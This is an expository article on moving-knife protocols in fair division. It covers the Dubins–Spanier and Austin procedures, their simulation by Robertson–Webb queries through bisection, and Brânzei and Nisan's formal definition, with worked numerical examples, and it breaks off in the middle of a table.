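# Moving-knife protocols in fair division: the intermediate value theorem and fixed-point theorems

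## The cake, the fairness notions and the first moving knife

Fair division is the study of how several people with equal claims can share a resource when they disagree about what its parts are worth. Mathematicians usually picture the resource as a cake with uneven toppings, which stands for anything divisible whose parts differ, such as a stretch of land or the hours of a day on a shared machine. Hugo Steinhaus formulated the problem in Poland during the Second World War, and economists and computer scientists have since also studied it.

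A protocol for dividing the cake is a list of instructions for questioning the players and handing out pieces according to their answers. Many protocols proceed in separate steps, in which one player makes a mark or another picks a piece. In a moving-knife protocol, somebody slides one or more knives continuously along the cake until a player calls "stop". Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published the first well-known protocol of this kind, with a single knife, in 1961. Later protocols use more knives to achieve stricter kinds of fairness.

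The known moving-knife protocols all work because a quantity that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero at some point, which is the intermediate value theorem. For many other fair divisions, the standard existence proofs use fixed-point theorems, which are deeper results about continuous maps in two or more dimensions. These proofs give no rule for stopping a knife. In 2026 researchers located much of the boundary between the two cases.

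### The model

The cake is the interval [0,1]. Each player i has a valuation V_i, which assigns a number to every piece and is usually given by a density v_i(x), high where the player likes the cake and low elsewhere. The value of an interval is the area under the density there. Valuations are therefore additive, meaning that two pieces that do not overlap are together worth the sum of their values. The whole cake is worth 1 to everyone. A single point is worth nothing, so it does not matter who gets the point where the knife cuts, and the value of [0,x] grows continuously as x increases, a property that every moving-knife argument uses.

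A player is hungry if every interval of positive length has positive value for that player. A piece may consist of several separate intervals, and it is connected if it is a single interval. Dividing the cake into n connected pieces takes n−1 cuts, the fewest possible, and people dividing land or time normally want connected pieces. An allocation gives each player one piece and leaves nothing over.

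The running example has three hungry players, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice likes all parts of the cake equally, so her density is 1 and [0,x] is worth x to her. Bob prefers the right-hand side, with density 2x, so [0,x] is worth x² to him. Carol prefers the left-hand side, with density 2(1−x), so [0,x] is worth 1−(1−x)² to her. The left half of the cake is worth 1/2 to Alice, 1/4 to Bob and 3/4 to Carol.

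### Four notions of fairness

Write A_i for the piece that player i receives. Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, define four notions, which are also the ones used here. An allocation among n players is

- proportional if V_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n for every player i;
- envy-free if V_i(A_i) ≥ V_i(A_j) for all players i and j;
- equitable if V_i(A_i) is the same number for every player i;
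- perfect if V_i(A_j) = 1/n for all players i and j.

*N-Person Cake-Cutting* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2011) uses the word "perfect" specifically for a division that is envy-free, equitable and efficient. A division is efficient if no other division helps one player without hurting another.

A perfect allocation has the other three properties, since every player sees n pieces of equal value. Envy-freeness implies proportionality when the whole cake is handed out. The n pieces are then worth 1 in total to each player, so if no piece is worth more to a player than their own, their own is worth at least 1/n. If cake can be discarded, the implication can fail. Throwing it all away leaves nobody envious, as Brânzei and Nisan point out, but it doesn't give the players their proportional shares. For two players, proportionality also implies envy-freeness, because someone who holds at least half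 cannot prefer the remainder. This converse fails for three players, and the first moving-knife protocol will provide an example.

An equitable allocation may or may not be envy-free. If Bob and Carol share the cake alone and cut it in the middle, with Carol on the left, each gets 3/4. That allocation is equitable and envy-free, but not perfect, because each values the other's half at only 1/4. If they swap halves, the allocation is still equitable, but each now gets 1/4 and envies the other.

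All four notions have approximate versions that allow an error ε. An allocation is ε-envy-free if V_i(A_i) ≥ V_i(A_j) − ε for all i and j, and ε-proportional if every player gets at least 1/n − ε by their own valuation. It is ε-equitable if the players' values for their own pieces differ by at most ε, and ε-perfect if every player's value for every piece is within ε of 1/n. Summing the inequalities as before shows that ε-envy-freeness implies ε-proportionality.

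Brânzei and Nisan also give a general condition that a fairness notion must meet for approximation to make sense. An allocation that is exactly fair for some valuations must still be ε-fair after the valuations change, provided that no player's value for any piece changes by more than ε/2. Envy-freeness meets this condition because a player's own piece loses at most ε/2 and another player's piece gains at most ε/2, so the resulting envy is at most ε. The condition is useful because a protocol with finitely many queries can determine a valuation only to within some error.

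### Two kinds of question

Comparing protocols requires specifying which queries they may use. The standard choice is the Robertson–Webb model, named after a 1998 book by Jack Robertson and William Webb, which allows two queries. In Eval_i(x,y), player i reports the value of the interval [x,y]. In Cut_i(x,α), player i marks the point y at which [x,y] reaches the value α. If worthless cake makes several points correct, a fixed rule picks one, such as the leftmost.

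Some authors allow only queries that start at the left end of the cake. For additive players this loses nothing, because other queries can be translated into these, as *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) shows. The value of [x,y] is the value of [0,y] minus that of [0,x]. To find where a piece starting at x reaches value α, one asks where [0,y] reaches α plus the value of [0,x]. Conventions also differ on which points a protocol may use. In the restricted model it may evaluate and cut only at the ends of the cake and at points returned by earlier Cut queries, while RW⁺ allows any point. Mackenzie and Suzuki note that for a fixed number of additive players, this choice does not affect whether some protocol can reach ε-envy-freeness using a number of queries polynomial in log(1/ε).

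The query complexity of a protocol is the number of queries it makes. This count leaves out the arithmetic between queries, however long it takes, so a protocol that asks the players few questions may still take a computer a long time to run.

Cut-and-choose, which appears in written records more than 2,500 years old, takes two queries. If Alice cuts and Bob chooses, the first query, Cut_Alice(0,1/2), returns the point 1/2, and the second, Eval_Bob(0,1/2), returns 1/4. Bob therefore values the right half at 3/4 and takes it, leaving Alice the left. Alice has exactly half by her own valuation and Bob has more than half by his, so neither envies the other. The chooser has the advantage. If Bob cuts instead, he marks the point 1/√2, about 0.707, where the left piece is worth 1/2 to him. Alice takes that piece, which she values at 0.707, and Bob gets exactly 1/2 by his own valuation.

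### The Dubins–Spanier knife

Cut-and-choose does not extend directly to three players, because two choosers may want the same piece. Dubins and Spanier avoided this conflict by letting the players compete for one piece at a time. A referee moves a knife slowly across the cake from left to right. As soon as the piece to the left of the knife is worth 1/n to one of the n players, that player calls "stop", takes the piece and leaves. Any fixed rule can break ties. The referee then continues from the cut, and the remaining players again wait for a piece worth 1/n of the original cake. The last player takes whatever remains.

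With Alice, Bob and Carol, the threshold is 1/3. Carol likes the left end best and calls first, when 1−(1−x)² = 1/3, which gives x = 1−√(2/3), about 0.184. The piece is then worth 0.184 to Alice and only 0.034 to Bob. Alice needs another third of the cake's length and calls next, at about 0.517. Bob, who would have waited until about 0.606, receives the rest of the cake. Each row below gives one player's values for the three pieces.

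| | Carol's piece, [0, 0.184] | Alice's piece, [0.184, 0.517] | Bob's piece, [0.517, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.184 | 0.333 | 0.483 |
| Bob | 0.034 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| Carol | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 |

The allocation is proportional by a general argument. Whoever calls gets a piece they value at exactly 1/n. The players who stay silent value each departing piece at no more than 1/n, so after n−1 departures the last player values the remaining cake at 1/n or more. For the same reason, nobody envies a player who left earlier. But a player who has left may envy a later one, because they have no control over how the others cut the rest. Alice envies Bob because she values his piece at 0.483 and her own at 0.333, and Carol envies Alice.

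A common variant changes the threshold after each departure. *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen, 2013) describes this version, in which, once the first player has left, the others call when the piece reaches 1/(n−1) of their value for the remaining cake. Alice would then call at 0.592, halfway along the remainder, and would no longer envy Bob. Carol would envy Alice more, because Alice's longer piece is worth exactly 1/2 to Carol.

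A truthful call is also safe, as Gasarch's lecture notes *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* explain. A player who calls before the threshold gets less than 1/n. A player who waits past it risks another player calling first and taking a piece that the waiting player values at more than 1/n. The remaining n−1 players would then share less than (n−1)/n of the cake by that player's valuation. But a truthful call is not always the best one. If Carol knew that Alice would call at 1/3, she could wait until just before that point and get almost 5/9 of the cake by her own valuation.

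Brânzei and Miltersen studied the game that results when all the players reason like this. They restricted each player to one threshold per round, fixed in advance, and assumed strictly positive densities. In every pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own thresholds, the allocation is envy-free. Strategic play can therefore remove the envy that truthful play leaves, provided the players know one another's valuations. Most work on protocols doesn't assume this knowledge and takes the answers to be truthful.

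### The same result without a knife

This procedure doesn't need a moving knife. Each player can mark in advance where they would call, and the referee can cut at the leftmost mark. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah makes this point in a lecture slide: "Moving knife is not really needed." For the three players, the first round takes three Cut queries, which return 0.333 for Alice, 0.577 for Bob and 0.184 for Carol. Carol's mark is leftmost, so she takes her piece. Two more queries, starting from 0.184, return 0.517 for Alice and 0.606 for Bob. The five queries complete the division with the same cuts as the moving knife.

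Banach and Knaster had found a procedure without a moving knife in the 1940s. In their "last diminisher" method, one player cuts off a piece worth 1/n, the others in turn may trim it if they think it too large, and the last player to trim it takes it. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2010), in *Divide-and-conquer*, observe that if the players mark the trimmings instead of cutting them, the method becomes a discrete version of Dubins and Spanier's.

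The referee also learns more from the marks than from a moving knife. When Carol calls, the referee learns where her threshold is but not how far away the others' are. With all three marks, the referee can cut anywhere between the first and second, which gives Carol more than 1/3 without harming the others. Brams and colleagues build a protocol on this idea, in which the last two players mark the halfway points of the remaining cake. If the referee always cuts midway between neighbouring marks, Carol receives 0.450, Alice 0.421 and Bob 0.538, each by their own valuation, and none of them envies another. The protocol does not guarantee an envy-free division, and Brams and colleagues give another three-player example in which it leaves envy.

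For n players, the marking version of Dubins–Spanier uses n + (n−1) + … + 2 Cut queries, or roughly n²/2. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz reduced this to about n log₂ n by using the marks to split the players into two equal groups, then splitting each group the same way. For a thousand players, that is about 10,000 queries instead of about 500,000. No deterministic protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor, whether or not the pieces are connected. *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* (2026) extends the limit to randomized protocols that give each player a connected piece. The number of queries needed for proportional division therefore depends only on the number of players, and a moving knife offers no advantage.

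### What a continuous movement could add

Marking in advance works here because each call depends on one player's valuation and a starting point that everyone can already see. Brânzei and Nisan describe Dubins–Spanier as the only moving-knife procedure that queries can reproduce exactly. In the others, one player's valuation determines the position of one knife while a different player decides when to stop, so neither could mark the place alone beforehand.

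For three players, moving knives can find an exactly envy-free division into connected pieces, which finitely many queries cannot guarantee. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) cites Walter Stromquist's theorem that no finite Robertson–Webb protocol always finds such a division for three or more players. The theorem depends on the restriction to connected pieces. If players may receive several separate intervals, the protocol in Aziz's *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) achieves exact envy-freeness using on the order of n⁶ log n queries. Queries can also approximate what a knife does exactly, but working out how many are needed requires the theorem behind moving knives.

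The intermediate value theorem states that if a function f is continuous on an interval [a,b], and f(a) and f(b) have opposite signs, then f(c) = 0 for some c between a and b. This is why a Cut query always has an answer, since the value of [0,x] minus α starts at −α and ends at 1−α. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use the theorem to divide a cake between two players. As a cut m slides from left to right, both players prefer the right-hand piece at the start and the left-hand piece at the end. So at some position both find the left piece at least as good and at least one is indifferent. The indifferent player takes the right piece, the other takes the left, and neither envies the other. For Alice and Bob this position is Bob's halfway point, 0.707.

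Bisection searches for the point that the theorem guarantees by evaluating f at the midpoint of the interval, keeping the half in which the sign changes, and repeating. To find Bob's halfway point with Eval queries alone, the first query is for the value of [0, 0.5]. This is 0.25, which is too small, so the point lies to the right. The value of [0, 0.75] is 0.5625, which is too large, and the value of [0, 0.625] is about 0.391, which is too small. After three queries, the point is known to lie between 0.625 and 0.75. Bisection never lands on 1/√2 exactly, because that number is irrational and every midpoint is rational, but each query halves the interval. After k queries its length is 1/2^k, so reducing the error to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 queries bring the error below one in a million, while checking a grid of equally fine points could take a million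 queries. This is an error in position. A short interval can still be valuable if the density is high there, but if the density never exceeds D, an interval of length ε/D is worth at most ε. Bob's density never exceeds 2, so a 21st query fixes his mark to within a millionth of the cake's value.

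## Austin's procedure: a half on which two players agree

Cut-and-choose favours the chooser. A perfect division avoids this because both players value both pieces at exactly 1/2. A single cut can produce a perfect division only if the players' halfway points coincide, but Alice's is at 0.5 and Bob's is at about 0.707. In 1982 A. K. Austin published a moving-knife procedure in the *Mathematical Gazette* that always finds a perfect division for two players, using two cuts.

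### Two knives moving together

A referee slides a knife across the cake from the left until the piece to its left is worth 1/2 to one of the players, who calls "stop". Suppose Alice calls first. She takes over this knife and places another at the left end of the cake. Then she moves both to the right, keeping the piece between them worth exactly 1/2 to her. Bob calls "stop" when that piece is also worth 1/2 to him. One player receives the middle piece and the other receives the rest.

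To prove that Bob always gets a chance to call, let c be the position of the left knife and let F(x) be Alice's value for [0,x]. If Alice is hungry, F is strictly increasing and has a continuous inverse, so the right knife stands at

r(c) = F⁻¹(F(c) + 1/2),

a formula that Hanke and Pires (2023), in *Connectedness in weighted consensus division of graphical cakes between two agents*, write out in full. The right knife therefore moves continuously with the left one, and so does Bob's value for the piece [c, r(c)], which we can call g(c).

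At the start, the knives are at 0 and at Alice's halfway point m, so g(0) is Bob's value for [0,m]. At the end, the left knife has reached m and the right knife has reached 1, so g(m) is his value for [m,1]. These two pieces make up the whole cake, so g(m) = 1 − g(0). Therefore g(0) and g(m) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, unless both equal 1/2. In either case, by the intermediate value theorem, Bob's value is exactly 1/2 for some position of the left knife between 0 and m, inclusive.

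For Alice and Bob, the knives stand at x and x + 1/2. Bob's value for the piece between them is (x + 1/2)² − x² = x + 1/4, which rises from 1/4 to 3/4 as x goes from 0 to 1/2. He calls "stop" at x = 1/4, and both players value [1/4, 3/4] at exactly 1/2.

On a round cake, one long knife can also find a division that both players consider equal. Alice turns the knife through 180 degrees, shifting it as necessary to keep half the value, by her measure, on each side. It finishes on the line where it started, but the two sides have changed places, so at some angle Bob must have valued them equally.

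The formula for r(c) fails if Alice gives no value to some interval. Suppose that Alice, who moves the knives, values only [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], and the other player values only the stretch in between. As soon as the left knife leaves 0, the right knife has to jump from 0.4 to beyond 0.6. The other player's value for the middle piece then jumps from 0 to 1 and never equals 1/2. Hanke and Pires, who did not find this case treated elsewhere, repair the procedure by holding the left knife still while the right knife crosses the stretch that Alice doesn't value. In the example, the other player then calls "stop" when the right knife is partway across.

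### The coin toss

A coin toss decides who gets the middle piece. If Bob always received it, Alice could use knowledge of his valuation to steer the knives so that he first called at [0.707, 1]. That piece is worth 1/2 to him but only 0.293 to her, and she would keep the other 0.707. With the coin toss, the same strategy leaves her with 0.707 or 0.293, each with probability 1/2.

Gasarch concludes in *Cut and Choose Misc* that both players have a reason to be honest even if they know each other's tastes. The incentive is mild, though. If a player misreports and the two pieces are really worth p and 1 − p to that player, the average outcome is still 1/2. Lying therefore replaces a certain half with a gamble of the same average value, which deters only players who dislike gambling.

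Gasarch also sketches a proof that no protocol with finitely many steps can guarantee a share worth exactly 1/2 to both players. Suppose that after some number of cuts, no combination of the pieces is worth exactly 1/2 to both. If one player cuts a piece in two, there are only finitely many new combinations, but the other player's values for the two parts can be any of infinitely many pairs of numbers. For some of those pairs, no new combination is worth exactly 1/2 to both, so the protocol may have to continue indefinitely. Allowing extra pieces makes exact envy-free division possible with finitely many queries, but it doesn't let a finite protocol guarantee such a share.

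### More pieces and unequal shares

Austin's method extends to any number k of pieces that both players value at 1/k. As Brânzei and Nisan describe it, Alice first marks the cake into k intervals worth 1/k each to her. Bob's values for these intervals add up to 1. If none is worth exactly 1/k to him, some are worth less and some more, so an interval worth less than 1/k must lie next to one worth more. Alice places her knives at the ends of one of these two intervals and slides them to the ends of the other, keeping the cake between them worth 1/k to her. At some point during the move, the piece between the knives is also worth exactly 1/k to Bob. The players set that piece aside, push the rest of the cake together and repeat with k − 1 pieces.

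For k = 3, Alice marks 1/3 and 2/3. Bob values the three intervals at 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9, so the players set the middle one aside as the first piece. They push [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1] together, and Alice slides her knives from the first interval towards the second. When the left knife is at c, the piece between the knives consists of [c, 1/3] and [2/3, 2/3 + c], which Bob values at 1/9 + 4c/3. This equals 1/3 at c = 1/6, so the second piece is [1/6, 1/3] with [2/3, 5/6], and the third is [0, 1/6] with [5/6, 1]. Both players value each of the three pieces at 1/3.

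This division takes four cuts, and k pieces take at most 2(k−1), because each of the k − 1 rounds adds no more than two. Some cakes need that many. If Alice values only the left half and Bob only the right, each half needs its own k − 1 cuts. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* shows that, for four pieces, the players can also apply the original procedure once to the whole cake and once to each half, which takes six cuts. The envy-free protocol for four players in *A moving-knife solution to the four-person envy-free cake-division problem* (Brams, Taylor and Zwicker, 1997) begins with two of the players making four equal pieces in this way.

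Equal pieces also work for unequal claims, provided the shares are rational numbers. If Alice is entitled to 1/3 of the cake and Bob to 2/3, they make three equal pieces and Bob takes two. This becomes wasteful when the denominator is large. A share of 37% would require 100 pieces and up to 198 cuts.

Two cuts are enough for any share t, even an irrational one, if the players join the ends of the cake to form a circle. Alice moves two knives around the circle, keeping a piece worth t to her between them, until Bob agrees that it is worth t. When t is 37%, Alice and Bob agree on the interval [0.315, 0.685].

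Hanke and Pires prove that Bob must at some point agree that the piece between the knives is worth t. Suppose he never does. By continuity, his value for the piece is then always above t or always below it. If it is always above, it exceeds t by at least some fixed δ > 0, because it has a minimum on the closed circle. Now lay pieces end to end around the circle, lap after lap, each worth t to Alice. After i pieces, Bob's total exceeds Alice's by at least iδ. But every complete lap is worth exactly 1 to both players, so their totals can differ only on the last incomplete lap, by at most 1. These two bounds contradict each other once i exceeds 1/δ. The case where Bob's value is always below t works the same way. When t = 1/2, two pieces make exactly one lap, and the argument reduces to Austin's comparison of the start and the end.

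The ends of the cake sometimes have to be joined into a circle. Suppose that Alice is entitled to 3/4 of the cake and Dave to 1/4, and that Dave values only the middle half, [1/4, 3/4], and values it uniformly. Every interval worth 3/4 to Alice contains the whole middle half, so Dave values it at 1. If Alice's knives can pass the point where the ends meet, they reach a piece consisting of [3/8, 1] and [0, 1/8], which both players value at 3/4. Dave receives the rest, [1/8, 3/8].

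Hanke and Pires apply the same theorem to branching cakes, which can represent rivers or road networks. They trace all the branches in one continuous order, treat the result as a circle and make the two cuts on it. If several branches meet at a single point, each player receives at most two connected pieces.

### Exact shares for more than two players

Austin's procedure can also give each of n players a piece worth exactly 1/n by their own valuation. For three players, Alice and Bob first divide the cake into halves, and each takes one. The third player and Alice then use the extended procedure to find a part of Alice's piece that both value at exactly one third of that piece. The third player takes this part and does the same with Bob. Alice and Bob each keep two thirds of a half, which is 1/3. The third player gets a third of each piece, and the two pieces made up the whole cake, so the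 total is also 1/3.

More players can join in the same way. When k players each hold exactly 1/k, a newcomer takes a part of each piece that both the newcomer and the piece's holder value at 1/(k+1) of that piece. Each holder keeps k/(k+1) of 1/k, which is 1/(k+1). The newcomer also ends up with 1/(k+1).

The result is equitable and proportional, but it need not be perfect or even envy-free, because the players agree only on the parts they negotiated together. Suppose Alice holds the middle piece [1/4, 3/4], Bob holds the two ends, and everything the third player, Dave, wants is in Alice's piece. Dave's third of Alice's piece is worth 1/3 to him and his third of Bob's is worth nothing, so he has exactly 1/3. But he values what Alice has left at 2/3, so he envies her. Perfect division for three players would require all three to agree on the value of every piece, which is a much harder problem.

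### Finding the cuts by bisection

A finite number of queries can't guarantee an exact half, but it can approximate one as closely as the players like. Brânzei and Nisan imitate Austin's procedure by checking selected knife positions instead of moving the knives continuously.

Both players mark their halfway points. Call the player whose mark is further to the right player 1, and let z be that mark. Player 1 values [0,z] at exactly 1/2. If player 2's value for it is within ε of 1/2, the search is over. Otherwise player 2 values [0,z] at more than 1/2 + ε, because player 2's halfway point lies to the left of z. With w = 1, player 2 therefore values [z,w] at less than 1/2 − ε.

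From here on, the search keeps two possible positions z < w for the right-hand cut, with matching left-hand cuts a and b. The following invariant holds after every round:

- [a,z] is worth exactly 1/2 to player 1 and more than 1/2 + ε to player 2;
- [b,w] is worth exactly 1/2 to player 1 and less than 1/2 − ε to player 2.

As player 1's knives move from the first piece to the second, player 2's value must therefore pass through 1/2. Each round has three queries. Player 1 marks the point m that splits [z,w] into two parts of equal value, and then the point m′ for which [m′,m] is worth 1/2. Player 2 evaluates [m′,m]. If the answer is within ε of 1/2, the protocol cuts at m′ and m. If it is larger, m replaces z and m′ replaces a. If it is smaller, m replaces w and m′ replaces b. The invariant still holds, and player 1's value for [z,w] has halved.

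As an example, suppose Alice divides the cake with Erin, who strongly prefers the left end. Erin's density is 3(1−x)², so she values [0, x] at 1 − (1−x)³. Her halfway point is about 0.206, which makes Alice player 1. At the start, z = 0.5 and w = 1, and Erin values the corresponding pieces [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] at 0.875 and 0.125. The table gives the first four rounds for ε = 0.001.

| Round | Piece offered by Alice | Erin's value | Right-hand cut now lies between |
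|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.25, 0.75] | 0.406 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 2 | [0.125, 0.625] | 0.617 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 3 | [0.1875, 0.6875] | 0.506 | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 4 | [0.21875, 0.71875] | 0.455 | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

With ε = 0.01, the search would have stopped in round 3. The exact cuts are at (3−√5)/4 and (5−√5)/4, or about 0.191 and 0.691. Both are irrational, so the bisection only approaches them.

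The search may not find a suitable piece before player 1's value for [z,w] falls below ε. This can happen if player 2 values a very short stretch of cake highly. The protocol then fixes the right-hand cut at z and looks for a left-hand cut between a and b. Player 2 values [a,z] at more than 1/2, and [b,z] at less than 1/2 because it lies inside [b,w]. So player 2 values [x,z] at exactly 1/2 for some point x between a and b. Player 1 values [a,b] the same as [z,w], at less than ε, so player 1's value for [x,z] is within ε of 1/2. Brânzei and Nisan use a second bisection for this last stage, but a single Cut query to player 2 finds x.

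Player 1's value for [z,w] starts at 1/2 and halves in each round, so the protocol takes O(log(1/ε)) queries. For an error of one in a million, 19 rounds are enough, or about 60 queries. This bound holds without any upper limit on the players' densities. Brânzei and Nisan's general method, in which the players mark the whole cake into tiny cells and the protocol reassembles them, takes queries in proportion to 1/ε. If the players exchange messages instead of answering a referee's queries, O(log(1/ε)) rounds of O(log(1/ε)) bits suffice, according to *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017).

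Brânzei and Nisan prove that every protocol that makes only two cuts needs Ω(log(1/ε)) queries, so none can improve on bisection by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses an adversary whose answers each shrink the intervals containing the two cuts by at most a factor of 100.

Austin's idea also works for some valuations that are not additive. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Deligkas, Filos-Ratsikas and Hollender, 2020) studies how to split a cake into two portions that each player values equally, which for two players is the same as perfect division. By the end of Austin's movement, the portions inside and outside the knives have swapped places, so the difference between Bob's values for them changes sign, even if his valuation is only continuous. Alice's valuation should be monotone, meaning that extra cake never makes a piece worth less to her, so that she can find where to put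 her second knife by bisection.

Deligkas and colleagues show that O(log²(L/ε)) queries suffice if at least one player's valuation is monotone, where L limits how fast the values can change as a cut moves. Searching for the second knife's position within a search for the stopping point gives a count of this form. If neither valuation has to be monotone, the worst-case number of queries is proportional to L/ε, so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires ten times as many queries.

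## What counts as a moving-knife protocol, and how queries imitate it

The bisection that imitates Austin's procedure relies on details of that procedure. A general proof that queries can imitate moving knives needs a definition of a moving-knife protocol, and so does any proof that some kind of fair division has no such protocol. The Robertson–Webb model covered protocols with separate steps, but for decades "moving knife" was only a name for a family of examples. Brânzei and Nisan supplied a definition in 2017, in a paper published in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted it to cover everything that people had called a moving-knife procedure and to be simple enough for a transparent proof.

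### A clock, knives and triggers

Under the definition, a protocol is a finite sequence of steps, each of which is a Cut query, an Eval query or a moving-knife step. The choice of each step may depend on the results of earlier steps, and the final allocation of pieces depends on all the results.

A moving-knife step runs from a time t₀ to a time t₁, both between 0 and 1, and uses a fixed number K of devices. Some devices are knives, whose values are positions on the cake. The others are triggers, whose values can be any real numbers. Write x_j(t) for the value of device j at time t. The devices must meet four conditions:

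- Device 1 is a knife whose position equals the time, so x₁(t) = t and the knife serves as a clock.
- Every later device depends only on the time and on the devices before it, so x_j(t) = F_j(t, x₁(t), …, x_{j−1}(t)).
- One player controls each of these later devices, and at most ℓ queries to that player reveal its value, where ℓ is a fixed number.
- If the players are hungry, F_j is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its value changes by at most some constant k times the total change in the time and the earlier devices.

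Everyone can see the devices' values, so the owner of one knife can react to the position of another. F_j may also depend in any way on information gathered before the movement began. For instance, a knife can start at a mark that a player made in an earlier step.

The outcome of the step consists of only three things: a trigger whose values at t₀ and t₁ have opposite signs, a time at which that trigger is zero, and the values of all the devices at that time. If the trigger passes through zero several times, the outcome may include any of those times, whereas in the usual picture the knives stop at the first call. Where the first call matters, the designer has to construct a trigger for which every zero gives a fair division, as Brânzei and Nisan do for one of the three-player procedures.

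The fourth condition is restricted to hungry players so that the definition allows knives placed by Cut queries. If a player gives no value to some stretch of cake, the point at which a piece reaches a given value can jump across that stretch, as the right-hand knife did in Hanke and Pires's example. Requiring continuity for all valuations would therefore exclude these knives, and also Austin's procedure, which uses them.

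Most results about these protocols concern those whose number of steps is bounded by a constant, whatever the valuations. Each movement counts as one step, although the knives pass through infinitely many positions. A moving-knife step therefore works like a third kind of query, one that returns exactly where a trigger is zero. One such query can provide more information than any finite number of Cut and Eval queries, which is how Austin's procedure reaches an exact half that no finite protocol can guarantee.

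Without the limit on the number of steps, the class would contain almost everything. Given enough queries, the general method of reassembling tiny cells approximates any fair division that always exists with a bounded number of cuts, without using knives.

### Austin's procedure as three devices

In this framework, Austin's procedure consists of two queries and one moving-knife step. Player 1 marks their halfway point z, and player 2 evaluates [0,z]. If the answer is 1/2, the players already have a perfect division. Otherwise, the moving-knife step runs from time 0 to time z with the three devices below. The last column gives the devices' values when Alice is player 1 and Bob is player 2.

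| Device | Who controls it | Value at time t | With Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left-hand knife | the referee | x₁ = t | t |
| 2, right-hand knife | player 1 | the point x₂ for which V₁([x₁,x₂]) = 1/2 | t + 1/2 |
| 3, trigger | player 2 | V₂([x₁,x₂]) − 1/2 | t − 1/4 |

Player 1 can place the right-hand knife with one Eval query and one Cut query, and player 2 needs at most two Eval queries for the trigger. So K = 3 and ℓ = 2. For Alice and Bob, the trigger rises from −1/4 at time 0 to 1/4 at time 1/2. The outcome consists of trigger 3, the time 1/4, and the device values 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The protocol then cuts at 1/4 and 3/4.

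The original procedure opens with a race in which both players wait to call "stop" first. This version omits the race because it only decided who would move the knives, and the trigger changes sign whichever player moves them.

### Robustness

Queries can seldom find the exact time at which a trigger is zero, so an imitation has to use approximate outcomes. An ε-outcome consists of a trigger that changes sign, a time at which that trigger is within ε of zero, and, for every device, a value within ε of its true value at that time. For an ordinary query, an ε-outcome is an answer within ε of the correct one.

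A slight error in one step can make some otherwise fair protocols grossly unfair. Brânzei and Nisan give the example of a variant of Austin's procedure. Player 1 again moves two knives, keeping a piece worth 1/2 to player 1 between them, and player 2 stops them when that piece is also worth 1/2 to player 2. If both players value the middle piece at exactly 1/2, player 2 receives it and player 1 receives the rest. Otherwise, player 1 receives the whole cake.

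With exact steps, the check always succeeds and the division is perfect. Suppose instead that Alice moves the knives for Erin, whose density is 3(1−x)², and the protocol looks for the stopping point by bisection. The exact cuts are irrational, but bisection tries only rational positions, so no finite number of rounds can find them. After 20 rounds, Erin's value for the middle piece is within a millionth of 1/2 but not equal to it, so Alice gets everything and Erin gets nothing.

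Brânzei and Nisan exclude such protocols by making robustness part of the definition. Suppose a protocol always produces an allocation that is fair in some sense, using at most r steps and C cuts. Now suppose each step returns an ε-outcome in place of its exact outcome, and the protocol chooses each next step based on the ε-outcomes so far. The protocol is robust if, for every ε > 0, it still finishes within r steps and C cuts, and its allocation is ε-fair in the same sense.

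Even in a robust protocol, a slight change in one answer can change who gets which piece. In the Dubins–Spanier protocol, suppose Alice's first mark almost coincides with another player's. An error of a millionth can then decide which of them leaves with a third of the cake and which stays for a piece that may be worth much more. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* notes this sensitivity and that the allocation is approximately proportional either way, which is all that robustness requires.

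Read literally, the condition is slightly too strict even for Austin's procedure. If Alice's two knives are each off by ε in opposite directions, the piece between them can be worth 1/2 + 2ε to her, so the division is not ε-perfect. Requiring each step to be accurate to within a small fixed fraction of ε fixes this, and bisection needs only a few more rounds to reach that accuracy.

### The simulation theorem

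Brânzei and Nisan assume that every player's density lies between two positive constants, δ and Δ. They prove that O(log(1/ε)) Robertson–Webb queries are then enough to find an ε-outcome for any moving-knife step and any trigger that changes sign during it.

The proof begins by limiting the speed of the devices. Let L_j be the greatest speed that device j can reach. The clock has L₁ = 1. Device j depends on the time and on j − 1 earlier devices, so its speed is at most k(1 + L₁ + … + L_{j−1}). If k is at least 1, the limit for device 2 is 2k, and the limit grows by a factor of 1 + k with each further device. Because the number of devices is fixed, some constant ζ limits all their speeds:

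|x_j(t) − x_j(s)| ≤ ζ·|t − s| for every device j and all times s and t.

Next comes the search. It keeps two times s < u at which the trigger has opposite signs, starting with s = t₀ and u = t₁. Each round goes as follows:

1. Player 1 marks the point z that divides [s,u] into two parts of equal value to player 1. Since the first knife's position is the time, z is also a moment between s and u.
2. The protocol finds the values of the other devices at time z in order, with at most ℓ queries for each.
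3. If the trigger is zero, the search is over. If it has the same sign at z as at s, then z replaces s. Otherwise z replaces u.

The protocol halves the interval by player 1's value, even though the midpoint is known, because the restricted query model doesn't let a protocol evaluate an arbitrary point. Player 1's valuation replaces a clock that the referee cannot read directly.

The table shows five rounds for Austin's procedure when Bob moves the knives for Erin. The left-hand knife runs from 0 to Bob's halfway point, 0.707. The trigger, Erin's value for the middle piece minus 1/2, is 0.475 at the start and −0.475 at the end.

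| Round | Left-hand knife | Right-hand knife | Trigger | Left-hand cut now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.866 | −0.377 | 0 and 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.791 | −0.239 | 0 and 0.354 |
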